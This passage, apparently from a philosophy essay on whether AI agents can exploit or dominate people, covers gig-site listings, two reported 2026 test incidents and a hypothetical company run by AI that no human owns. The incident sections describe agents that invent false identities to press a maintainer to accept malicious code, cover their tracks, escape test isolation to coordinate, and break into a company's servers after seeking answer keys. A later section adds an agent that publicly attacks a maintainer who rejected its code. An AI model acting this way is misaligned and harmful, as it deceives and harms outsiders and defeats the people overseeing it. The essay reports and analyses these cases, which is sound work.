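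The study does not reliably show how many people found work on the site. Its text gives 50,953 applications but one of its tables gives 29,953, and its figures for filled places also conflict. It is clearer that workers greatly outnumbered jobs. The listings, some of which asked for hundreds of people, offered 12,049 places in total, while the site said that 539,000 workers had registered, or about 45 for every place. Many of them had probably signed up out of curiosity.

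It is harder to tell who holds power on the job board than at the shop. Whoever posts a task sets its price and decides whom to accept, but has very little power over any particular worker, who can ignore the listing. The site has more power because it writes the rules, which allowed a requester to collect proof of a finished task before owing anyone money. It is also the only party a worker can be sure of finding if she wants to complain.

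Benn and Lazar's distinction between interactional and structural complaints applies here. The interactional complaint about an unpaid Instagram follow is sound but trivial, and it depends on a culprit nobody can identify. The structural complaint is that the site lets thousands of people work before anyone has promised to pay them, and hides who asked them to. We can make that complaint without knowing whether the requester was a person.

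### Is the beneficiary hidden or missing?

Some listings suggest that an AI agent was seeking something for itself. One offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell and included the line "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar consider the posting consistent with an agent having written it. But a hobbyist who wanted a robot on her desk might have told her agent to write this, in which case she would be the one who benefited.

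Seven other listings were for programming and design work. An account that had used the name "Cursor Agent" posted them, apparently from inside a code editor. If an assistant did this without its user's knowledge, the user would still have received the finished code. She would be a little like Malmqvist and Szigeti's fortunate son, who has no idea where his money comes from. But she set the assistant to work, so she has more reason than the son, who did nothing, to find out how it got the job done.

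Another listing comes closer to having no beneficiary. It asked workers to phone a public institution, check its opening hours and send the answer to 127.0.0.1, an address that on any computer refers to that same computer. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as a sign of automation, since a program would use that address to reach something on its own machine. But a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the answer to her own computer, and nobody would have received it unless the requester also collected answers in some other way.

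Even so, somebody presumably built the system hoping to use what workers found out, which makes the case similar to that of the shirts with the bad dye. An agent costs money to run, so unless no human owns it, an AI employer usually starts out with a person who pays for it and expects something in return. But that person may never benefit, or may lose interest while the agent carries on.

These possibilities can look the same to the worker. Suppose Marta sees a listing that offers $25 for a photograph of a bridge near her home. She spends an afternoon getting a good one, sends it with her application and never hears back. Three things might have happened.

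| What happened | Who gains from the photograph | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer needed the photograph and used a script to post the listing | The engineer | The engineer |
| An agent was writing a report for the engineer and posted the listing without telling her | The engineer, who has never heard of Marta | The engineer, by limiting what the agent could do |
| The engineer cancelled the report, but the agent carried on and saved the photograph where nobody would look | Nobody | The engineer, by shutting the agent down |

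In the first story, the engineer took Marta's work for nothing. Most accounts would call this exploitation if she used Marta's need for money to get it, though some people would simply call it cheating. In the second, the engineer benefits from the same unpaid work but hasn't knowingly taken advantage of anyone. She ordered a report and might have been happy to pay for the photograph, so it is harder to say that the agent exploited Marta on the engineer's behalf, as the factory owner might underpay the seamstresses on a brand's orders.

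In the third story, there really is no beneficiary. If exploitation requires somebody to gain, and the agent cannot, then nobody has exploited Marta. But she has still lost an afternoon, and the engineer let the agent make offers to strangers. Marta can reasonably ask the engineer for the $25 even if nobody gained, just as a neighbour can ask the owner of an escaped dog to pay for a torn coat.

An accurate "AI" label on the listing would not help Marta much, because it would apply in both the second story and the third. She would learn more from the name of a person responsible for the account. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels and also propose changing the payment system so that a requester could not close a task people had applied for without either paying the applicants or formally rejecting them. Marta would then at least get an answer, without the site first having to find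 out whether anyone had looked at her photograph.

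## Unauthorised acts by AI agents in 2026: can an AI gain?

Marta could not find out whether anybody wanted her photograph. Investigators know much more about two incidents from July 2026 because they had records of what the AI agents wrote and did. In one, an agent tried to trick a software maintainer into approving harmful code. In the other, hundreds of agents broke into a company. No human seems to have wanted either result, so if anyone stood to gain directly, it was the agents.

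### The maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July it was asking agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran this test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

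In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, but maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used these false identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to other people to get them to run harmful code.

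The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some of the 19 actions had limited effects.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so to complete its task. Mistakes in the instructions sometimes made the task harder, but in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as AISI intended.

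### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI was testing how well agents running its models could exploit software flaws. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

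The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

METR judged that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the program that scored them. They had first appeared to be looking for the answers to the test. In July, a month before METR published its account, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the right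 answers anyway, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, likened the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not make this check. The agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

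### Did the agents get what they wanted?

On a goal-satisfaction view, an agent gains when it achieves a goal. The case of the factory owner who broke his father's record suggested a narrower rule, on which achieving a goal counts as a gain only if the victim's work, body or property was the means. The agents did try to use other people in this way. One needed the maintainer's approval, and the others used Hugging Face's servers.

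The maintainer turned the agent down, so at most this was attempted exploitation. The maintainer spent some time on the proposal, as the seamstresses did on the unsaleable shirts, but the seamstresses gave the owner the work he asked for. The maintainer did not give the agent the approval it sought, and the scrutiny was no use to it.

Whether the other agents gained from attacking Hugging Face depends on which goal we consider. They got in and reached some data, but a step towards a goal is not always a gain, just as a burglar gains nothing by climbing through the window of an empty house. If their goal was a passing score, the attack was pointless, because they did not need it to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which distinguishes the goals OpenAI set from whatever the agents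 were pursuing. On this view, only the agents' own goals matter, and investigators have to infer those from what the agents wrote and did.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. If helping the group was one of an agent's aims, it may have gained even by failing its own task, like the legal aid lawyer who counts a test case as a win for herself.

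Timing is also a problem, because a scorer usually marks a task after the agent has submitted its work, when the agent's run may be over. The agent would then have to gain from something that happened after it had stopped existing. Philosophers disagree about whether a novelist can benefit from becoming famous after her death. The simplest goal-satisfaction view implies that she can, and it would imply the same about the agent.

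### The thermostat objection

If achieving a goal is enough for a gain, a thermostat gains whenever the room reaches 20 degrees. Because it uses the householder's gas to heat the room, even the narrower rule would count it as benefiting at her expense. This suggests that people mean something more by "gain" than achieving a goal.

One reply is that only something with beliefs can have goals in the relevant sense. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that even thermostats have beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing to what we can learn from its wiring, whereas we need the agents' false belief about the scorer to explain why hundreds of them attacked a company because of a check that did not exist.

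On another reply, a system must make plans to be able to gain. The agent in AISI's test considered a new identity when its proposal ran into trouble, and the agents in OpenAI's test divided up the work and assigned one another tasks. A thermostat in a room with an open window makes no plans and just leaves the heating on.

Requiring beliefs and plans rules out the thermostat, but perhaps not a chess program, which keeps track of the board and looks several moves ahead. Yet few people think it gains by winning. Joel Feinberg held that a thing has a good of its own only if it has interests, and that interests must grow out of wants or strivings. A car needs oil, for example, but has no interest in getting any. This seems right, but whether an AI agent can gain then depends mostly on whether it wants anything. The fact that its goals came from training doesn't show that it lacks wants, since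 people also get many of their goals from evolution and their parents.

AISI's later research complicates the claim that the agent had beliefs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated versions of the original test. It often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often when the researchers edited its progress summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

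If a belief is something that guides action, it is hard to say what Mythos 5 believed, because what it said about its victims made so little difference to what it did. However, it may have talked itself into believing what it said, as people do. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning", and reasoning can hardly be motivated without a goal. AISI also warned that a model's written reasoning is not enough to show what drove its actions. There is therefore better evidence that the agent persistently pursued a goal than there is about what it believed.

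### Can an AI agent be better off?

On a welfare view, someone gains only if things go better for them, so only a welfare subject can gain. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing AI systems may well be welfare subjects. They focus on language agents, which use a language model to keep a written record of what they have observed, what they want and what they plan to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these recorded states can play the same role as human beliefs and desires. In a 2023 experiment, for example, researchers put 25 such agents in a simulated town and gave one the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited other agents and decorated a café.

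They then consider the main theories of wellbeing. On desire theories, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so an agent with desires could do well or badly. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and achievement, are good for whoever has them, and an agent might have some of these. Hedonism, on which only pleasure matters, gives less reason to think a machine could gain. But some hedonists think pleasure is the attitude of being pleased about something, and perhaps an agent could have that attitude without any sensation.

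Many people would object that nothing can be good for an agent unless it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny this. Part of the case for their view is that things can go badly for people without affecting their experience. For example, a woman whose husband deceives her seems worse off even if she never finds out. If she is, a defender of AI wellbeing can ask why a being must have feelings at all for anything to be good or bad for it.

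The case of the deceived wife doesn't settle whether an AI without consciousness can gain, because the wife is conscious. Consciousness might be necessary for having any wellbeing, even if some things that affect wellbeing aren't experiences. Willem van der Deijl goes further and argues that welfare consists entirely in experience, because this best explains why only sentient beings have welfare. Gwen Bradford objects that philosophers aren't entitled to claim that wellbeing requires consciousness unless they can give a good reason for it.

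James Fanciullo argues in *Are Current AI Systems Capable of Well-Being?* (2025) that the leading versions of all three theories do not imply that current systems have wellbeing. Chris Heathwood's work on desire suggests one reason. Heathwood thinks that a desire bears on wellbeing only if its object genuinely attracts the person. Someone who drags himself to a dull meeting wants to go in the sense that he is disposed to get himself there, but the meeting doesn't attract him.

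OpenAI's agents were certainly disposed to pursue a passing score, but it is much less clear that anything attracted them. When agents discovered the other agents, they often expressed great excitement in their reasoning, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" However, a model trained on human writing might write this whether or not it felt anything.

If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, an agent that tricked a maintainer and completed its task could be better off for it. It could then meet the benefit condition as a human fraudster does, although we would still have to show that it had taken unfair advantage of someone. If their critics are right, the agent could not meet a welfare version of that condition, whatever it achieved. The dispute would matter less if Ehring is right that exploiters need not objectively benefit, since it might then be enough for the agent to have goals or desires.

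I think this supports a goal-based view. A maintainer shouldn't need a theory of consciousness to recognise exploitation, any more than the seamstresses should need a chemist's report. But the goal must belong to something that can form beliefs and plans, otherwise the view would also cover thermostats.

Anyone who accepts that AIs can have wellbeing must also consider whether developers exploit AI agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its own purposes and accidentally gave some of them tasks they could not complete. If failing was bad for those agents, they may have had a complaint against OpenAI before Hugging Face did.

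### What the developers gained

The incidents disrupted the work of the people running the tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its Astra model. AISI stopped its related evaluations and began rebuilding its controls.

AISI and Anthropic also learned from the attack. AISI (2026) describes a further investigation into how failures of alignment, meaning failures to act as intended and within set limits, contributed to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same records, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic restarted the worst run from a particular point with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays and three other models in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks,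 targeted real GitHub project in test*. If this helps Anthropic to build a better model, the company will have benefited from an agent's attack on a third party.

This doesn't make Anthropic an exploiter, any more than Zwolinski's builder exploits anyone by rebuilding a house after an arson attack. A developer would come much closer to exploitation if it repeated the test unchanged because it found the strangers' reactions useful. It would then be using the strangers as unpaid experimental subjects, whereas Andon Labs pays the people who work for Luna.

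The actual organisations, AISI and OpenAI, were less innocent than the builder. AISI says it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had seen signs as early as May that agents were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios. Neither fact suggests that anyone wanted outsiders to get hurt, but both organisations ran these tests to learn something, and people who had not agreed to take part bore some of the risk. The most obvious charge against them is carelessness. A charge of unfair advantage would become more plausible if they kept collecting the benefits while leaving outsiders with the risks.

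### Exploited, dominated or harassed?

The agent probably did not dominate the maintainer. Pettit counts misleading someone about their options as interference, so the agent did try to interfere. But it needed the maintainer's permission, and the maintainer could and did refuse the code, so the maintainer was not at the agent's mercy. GitHub, which hosts the project, then helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind.

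Another maintainer has a stronger case. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how he rejected code that an autonomous agent had written for matplotlib, a charting library. The agent then published a personal attack on him to force him to change his mind. If it could do this whenever he turned it down, it had some power over his decisions, though Pettit would also ask whether it knew this. Gädeke would ask how other people responded. An agent whose accusations everyone ignores is a nuisance, but it could become something worse if employers and colleagues habitually believed such attacks.

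Hugging Face is a company, and the intrusion was more like a burglary. The agents had full control of at least one of its machines, but the company detected them and responded.

"Harassed" is a better word for what happened to both maintainers, and the agent in AISI's test also tried to deceive people. Neither "harass" nor "deceive" requires anyone to gain, like "abuse" in the case of the medical students, though both normally imply some intention. Someone who denies that AI agents have intentions could say instead that the agent produced misleading messages, but the maintainer would still have had to deal with them.

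These plainer words leave out why the agent chose a maintainer. The maintainer's approval would have put the code into software that other people use. Open-source projects also invite proposals from strangers, and the agent tried to use this openness against the project. We can call that exploiting a weakness, as a chess player exploits a hole in her opponent's defence, without deciding whether the agent gained.

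They also leave out who was protecting whom. AISI says that several of the attempts came close to succeeding and failed because people were vigilant. Some of those people had no part in the test, and many open-source maintainers work without pay. If more agents send them malicious code, maintainers will have more to check, and AI developers will benefit whenever maintainers catch it. Maintainers would then have a structural complaint of the kind Benn and Lazar describe, and the humans who benefit could offer to pay for the checking.

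## Firms run by AI that no human owns

In both incidents of July 2026, people had started the AI agents and could shut them down, and the organisations running the tests learned from what went wrong. A hypothetical company run by AI agents could in principle end up with no human directing it or profiting from it.

Halyard repairs the cooling systems of data centres. AI agents find its customers, set its prices and hire its staff. It employs three hundred human technicians, because hiring people to squeeze behind a row of servers and change a pump is still cheaper than using robots. Its customers and suppliers are other companies run by AI agents. Halyard's founder wrote into its rules that it should increase its computing power as fast as it can, and then gave up every claim on the company. Each year, after paying its staff and replacing worn-out equipment, Halyard spends everything it has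 left on more chips and electricity. Petra, one of the technicians, earns much less than she would in a fair market, but no shareholder gets the difference.

### The economy around Halyard

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how an economy might come to contain companies like this. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Companies mostly make what people want because they depend on people as workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. A company that insisted on close human oversight would also fall behind its rivals.

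Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, and almost all economic activity might eventually serve "human-irrelevant goals". In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues mention only in passing that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves".

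People could bring about such an economy while trying to profit from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells a story by Critch and Russell in which clusters of automated companies end up trading only with one another. Human shareholders help cause this by revolting whenever their company's returns lag behind those of fully automated competitors.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit's contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline. He argues that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise and fight back. This is a fair criticism of how little the scenario includes about conflict. But Kulveit and colleagues do give a reason why people would not simply stop the process, which is that companies would use their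 growing wealth to influence the governments and culture that people would need to resist.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal entity for AI called the A-corp, accepts that A-corps might come to control a large part of the economy. It replies that humans could still vote, tax and regulate. This reply depends on governments continuing to listen to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much reason to listen.

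Petra has a job at Halyard only because machines cannot yet do it more cheaply. Once they can, Halyard will have no use for her and so no way to exploit her. She will instead face what Young calls marginalisation.

### Can a company have no members?

An American limited liability company, or LLC, can own property, make contracts and go to court. Its owners are its "members", and a private document called the operating agreement sets out how it is run. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that a founder can leave an LLC under the control of software in four steps:

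1. She sets up the company and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers the software, and the machines it runs on, to the company.
4. She leaves.

The last step is the controversial one, because an LLC without members normally dissolves. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, explains that under the model statute behind more than twenty states' laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the operating agreement can change or remove that limit. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

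Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, points out that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that lost its last member would stop being an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute deals with companies with no members. Scherer also thinks that courts would find the result too strange to allow. Bayern argues against this too, but the wording of a statute can't refute it because it is a prediction about what judges would do.

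Even if Scherer is right, Bayern thinks a founder could get much the same result by other means. She could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or she could pay a thousand scattered strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay twenty of them to vote no every time. At most 980 would vote yes, so no change could pass. Only one state would have to permit such arrangements, because states generally don't interfere in the internal affairs of companies formed elsewhere.

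These arrangements differ in who could gain from them. A founder who stays on as the only member can normally rewrite the agreement and take the money. The thousand strangers cannot change anything, but if the agreement entitled them to a share of the profits, they would be beneficiaries without power, like the baby who inherited a block of flats. For Halyard to have no human beneficiary, its agreement has to prevent it from paying members as well as prevent members from interfering.

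Other critics accept that the method works and are alarmed by it. LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), argues that legal entities without human controllers would greatly worsen the threat from AI. Bayern treats this danger as a separate question and accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes his method depends on.

Lawmakers have since begun to write rules for companies run by AI but have tended to keep a human or an existing company involved. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents one such plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which develops AI agents, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would need votes from three-fifths of each house's members to pass.

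A Delaware bill would create a new kind of company that is managed by an AI agent and needs no directors or employees, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The company would still need a member, or owner, to put up the money. That member could be another company, so a memberless LLC might qualify if the officials who control admission allowed it. The bill is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

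Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further when he announced his own plan. Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* describes companies that AI would own and operate, with human shareholders optional. But the bill itself requires a human administrator to oversee operations, as The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* reports. Halyard is therefore closer to Bayern's reading of existing law than to either of these bills.

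### The missing forty hours

Suppose Petra works 100 hours and spends her wages on goods that took people 60 hours to produce. The other 40 hours of her labour go into Halyard's new chips and generators. Petra is exploited according to the labour formula, which compares the hours a person works with the hours of labour that went into what she consumes. No human counts as an exploiter, because no human consumes the surplus.

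The formula gave the same result after the factory fire, but the fire destroyed the surplus, whereas Halyard still has it in the form of machines. Only the chips that wear out while Halyard is planning repairs are a cost of those repairs, because it could do the same work without the extra ones. Buying extra chips every year doesn't make them a normal cost of repairs, although regular fires would have been a normal cost of whatever the city produced. Halyard might lose customers to faster-growing rivals if it stopped buying the extra chips, but it still wouldn't need them to change a pump.

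In each of the following cases, a worker gives 100 hours and receives 60.

| Case | Where the other 40 hours go | Does any human count as an exploiter? |
|---|---|---|
| A factory with an idle owner | Goods the owner consumes | Yes |
| A factory after an unexpected fire | Nowhere, because the goods burn | No |
| Halyard, with suppliers that no human owns | Chips and generators | No |
| Halyard, with a chip maker that has idle human shareholders | Partly goods the shareholders consume | Yes |

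As the last row shows, one ownerless company in today's economy would still make plenty of people richer. To remove every human beneficiary, we have to suppose that no human owns Halyard's suppliers or their suppliers. Taxes would bring human beneficiaries back. If the government took 30 of the 40 hours and spent them on pensions, retired people would count as exploiters, like the bedridden man who lives on other people's taxes. If it gave those 30 hours to Petra instead, she would receive 90 hours and the gap would fall to 10.

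A thrifty human owner causes a different problem. Suppose she puts all her profits back into her factory and consumes almost nothing except bread she bakes herself. The formula hardly counts her as an exploiter, although she could spend next year's profit on a yacht. One solution is to count the goods a person's income could buy, even if she doesn't buy them. This classifies the thrifty owner as an exploiter and leaves the result for Halyard unchanged, because no human can spend its surplus.

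The formula becomes less informative as machines do more of the work. Suppose they make nearly everything people use, so that a comfortable week's shopping takes only two hours of human labour in total to produce. If Petra works 40 hours a week and lives comfortably, 38 of her hours are unpaid, and her rate of exploitation is 38 divided by 2, or 1,900 per cent. The rate shows that most human work now goes into things no human uses, but it doesn't measure how badly anyone is treating Petra.

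Machines also make it harder to explain why we should count human labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Paul Wolff's objection that Marx's choice of labour is arbitrary, because one could build the same theory on corn. In Halyard's economy we could use electricity. The exploited party would then be the power station, since it produces more electricity than building and running it uses.

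G. A. Cohen defended Marx's charge of exploitation without claiming that labour creates value. He argued that workers produce the things that have value, and that capitalists take part of their value. This argument works less well for Halyard, because human workers no longer produce everything it sells without help from AI agents, and no capitalist takes part of the value.

### Can Halyard gain?

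Some accounts require that someone gain from exploitation, so whether they apply here depends largely on whether Halyard itself can gain. If it can, on Wertheimer's account it exploits Petra just by paying her too little. Vrousalis requires domination for self-enrichment, and Halyard does get richer, but his 2013 paper ties an exploiter's benefit to well-being, which Halyard may not have. Young and McKeown describe labour that passes from one social group to another. Even if Halyard can gain, to call this exploitation they would also have to count AI companies as a social group with higher standing than workers.

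When people say that a company has benefited, they usually mean that its shareholders have, so this doesn't show that a company can gain by itself. Foundations are a better test, because they have money and aims but no owners. If a medical foundation paid its nurses far too little in order to treat more patients, it would be reasonable to say that it exploited the nurses, even though it had no shareholders. But the patients would gain, so there would still be human beneficiaries.

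The blogger Scott Alexander (2016) suggests in *Ascended Economy?* that firms run by AI will nearly always trace back to humans. The first companies had to sell things to people. Later companies could sell to those companies, but each existed because of some human demand further along the chain. Similarly, a company that owns another company must have got its first money from somebody. Alexander concludes that "it all bottoms down in humans", although he adds "is this right?" in brackets.

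Some foundations suggest that it isn't quite right. A donkey sanctuary benefits donkeys, even if it also pleases its donors. But suppose a rich man leaves money to keep a lamp burning at his tomb forever. A century later nobody visits, and the foundation pays a caretaker very little to buy the oil and trim the wick. The lamp gains nothing, and the dead man probably doesn't either. Yet the caretaker seems to have the same complaint about her pay as an equally underpaid worker at the donkey sanctuary.

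Alexander describes some exceptions himself. In one, a philanthropist sets up a charity built to keep promoting mathematical research whatever people want. He thinks such bodies would have little influence, because their power would depend on their share of the money. But a body that never pays anything out can increase its share. If Halyard began with 0.1 per cent of an economy's wealth and grew by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's wealth grew by 3 per cent, it would own half of everything after about 105 years.

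Another of his exceptions is a loop between two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to mine more steel. Suppose it takes 10 tonnes of steel to make a robot, and a robot produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. The two companies can then grow by 20 per cent with each generation of robots, without selling anything to a human. Alexander thinks such a loop could form only by accident, unless a rich person paid for it, and he can't see why anyone would.

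Halyard's founder did something similar, perhaps because he expected to make money at first, or liked the idea of a company that ran itself. Alexander's argument is mostly about where companies come from, and it doesn't show that they will keep serving the people who started them or bought from them. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and whole industries exist in which "robots serve robots". Unlike Halyard, which pays no dividends, even these robots pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators, so some people still gain.

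A company's gains, then, need not consist of gains for humans. On a welfare view, they must still be gains for somebody, so Halyard can gain only if its AI agents are welfare subjects. On a goal-based view, Halyard gains from Petra's work if it has an aim, its agents form beliefs and plans in pursuing that aim, and her work is a means to it. The caretaker's complaint gives another reason to prefer the goal-based view, on which Halyard can exploit Petra even if nothing is good or bad for the company. Someone who rejects this view can say that Halyard underpays Petra unfairly but doesn't exploit her, though the difference is rather small from her point of view.

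### Halyard as an employer

Halyard can cut Petra's shifts or dismiss her. On Pettit's view, it dominates her if it is an agent, knows it has this power, and faces no effective check. Whether it dominates her doesn't depend on what it gains.

Gädeke's view leads to the same answer for a different reason. Courts enforce Halyard's contracts and protect its property, so institutions support its power over Petra. Unlike the superintelligence that took over the world in one night, Halyard has the ordinary legal authority of an employer. The judges and officials who uphold that authority are, in Gädeke's term, peripheral agents.

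If Halyard's software is too simple to be an agent, Petra's situation resembles Blunt's apartheid machines. The founder is the departed lawgiver, and the operating agreement is the law that nobody inside the company can change. The important difference is that people outside Halyard can still control it. Bayern says a memberless company is subject to regulation like any other, and that the state might bring an action to dissolve it. A law against unfair dismissal would protect Petra as well at Halyard as anywhere else, if somebody enforced it.

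A firm run by AI would lack some of the less formal restraints on human managers. In Fasken's summary, critics of the Delaware plan point out that people in business have consciences and worry about their reputations, their jobs and going to prison. A human manager might be ashamed to dismiss Petra the week before Christmas, or afraid that her neighbours would hear of it. Halyard might be deterred only by the risk of losing money or being dissolved, so Petra would have to rely more on the law.

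### An economy with nobody in charge

Suppose Petra decides to leave and finds that every other employer is a company like Halyard. None of them sets the general level of wages. For Lovett and Pettit, these companies would be a "mere multitude", and the economy as a whole would not dominate her, although each company might dominate its own staff. Gourevitch would have trouble finding owners here who mean to defend the property system, but voters and officials might still defend it.

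AI-run companies may also find it easier to act together than the thirty mill owners did, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If copies of one model ran most companies, each copy might be able to predict what the others would do, and they could become one of Lovett's latent teams without meeting. Bales notes that it is unclear how to count AI systems. If all the copies were one agent, someone would be in charge of the economy after all. Similar behaviour alone wouldn't prove that they are one agent, since separate thermostats also behave alike.

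If the companies really are separate, the best case for calling this domination is Roberts's reading of Marx, on which market forces dominate workers and owners alike. This reading fits Petra fairly well, since Marx wrote that the profit capitalists take from labour ends up "strengthening that very power whose slave it is", and Petra's unpaid hours do this. It fits the companies less well. Competition stopped the two mill owners from having the shorter day they would both have preferred, but it doesn't keep Halyard from anything it would rather do, because Halyard's only aim is growth.

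Bales's other terms for losing power seem more accurate. Relative disempowerment is roughly what he calls disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment is a form of incapacitation. Neither requires a dominator. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand. But a farmer keeps cattle for a reason, and in an economy of Halyards there need not be anyone who has a reason for keeping people.

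People might also take some time to notice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "Hollow Economy" for an economy in which measured output is high but people get little real benefit and have little control. Spending on new chips and power stations counts towards GDP as investment, so GDP could grow quickly while the shops stayed half empty.

### What Petra can ask for, and from whom

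If a human owner had taken Petra's 40 hours, she could demand the money back from him. Halyard has no such owner, but something could still be recovered, because its chips and generators still exist and a court or tax office could make it sell some of them. In one way this would be easier to justify than taking money from an owner, since no human would be poorer for it. *How to Count AIs* suggests that taxes might also distort AIs' behaviour less than people's, because AIs may have no clear sense of leisure.

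This argument is weaker if Halyard's agents are welfare subjects, because taking Halyard's chips might then harm them. Evidence that they are welfare subjects would make it more obvious that Halyard is an exploiter, but it would also strengthen Halyard's claim to fair treatment.

The choice of word makes some practical difference. The natural remedy for exploitation is higher pay or a share of the surplus, but if Petra's complaint is domination, the remedy is to limit what Halyard can do to her, and a pay rise alone would not be enough. She can have both complaints at once. Even if "exploitation" were the wrong word because nobody gains, she could still ask for a fair wage, just as the seamstresses could when the shirts were worthless.

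Petra may find it harder to know whom to resent. People normally resent others for ill will or indifference, and there may be nobody at Halyard capable of either. She could resent the founder, who started something he knew he would be unable to stop, or the legislators who allowed it. But after sixty years the founder may be dead, and the legislators may never have imagined such a company. Her position would then be like Sandy's, since nearly everyone still alive would have acted within accepted rules.

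Young's model of responsibility was meant for situations like Sandy's, and three of its four guides (power, interest and collective ability) still help. Legislators, regulators and anyone who can cut off Halyard's electricity have power. Petra and her colleagues have the strongest interest, because they have the most to gain from a change. Bodies such as unions have collective ability, although Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when companies can use AI instead of people.

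Privilege is mostly no guide here, because no human group benefits. But Young asked more of privileged people because they could adapt to change without serious deprivation, and the same is true of Halyard if it cannot suffer. If Halyard also cannot be responsible for anything, people will have to make the changes for it.

In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) gives an account of responsibility that doesn't depend on who benefits. Dominators, the people they dominate and peripheral agents all share political responsibility because they help sustain the structure by occupying positions in it. They have to acknowledge and undermine these positions instead of simply using them. Bystanders who play no part in the structure have only a limited responsibility to support the struggle against domination.

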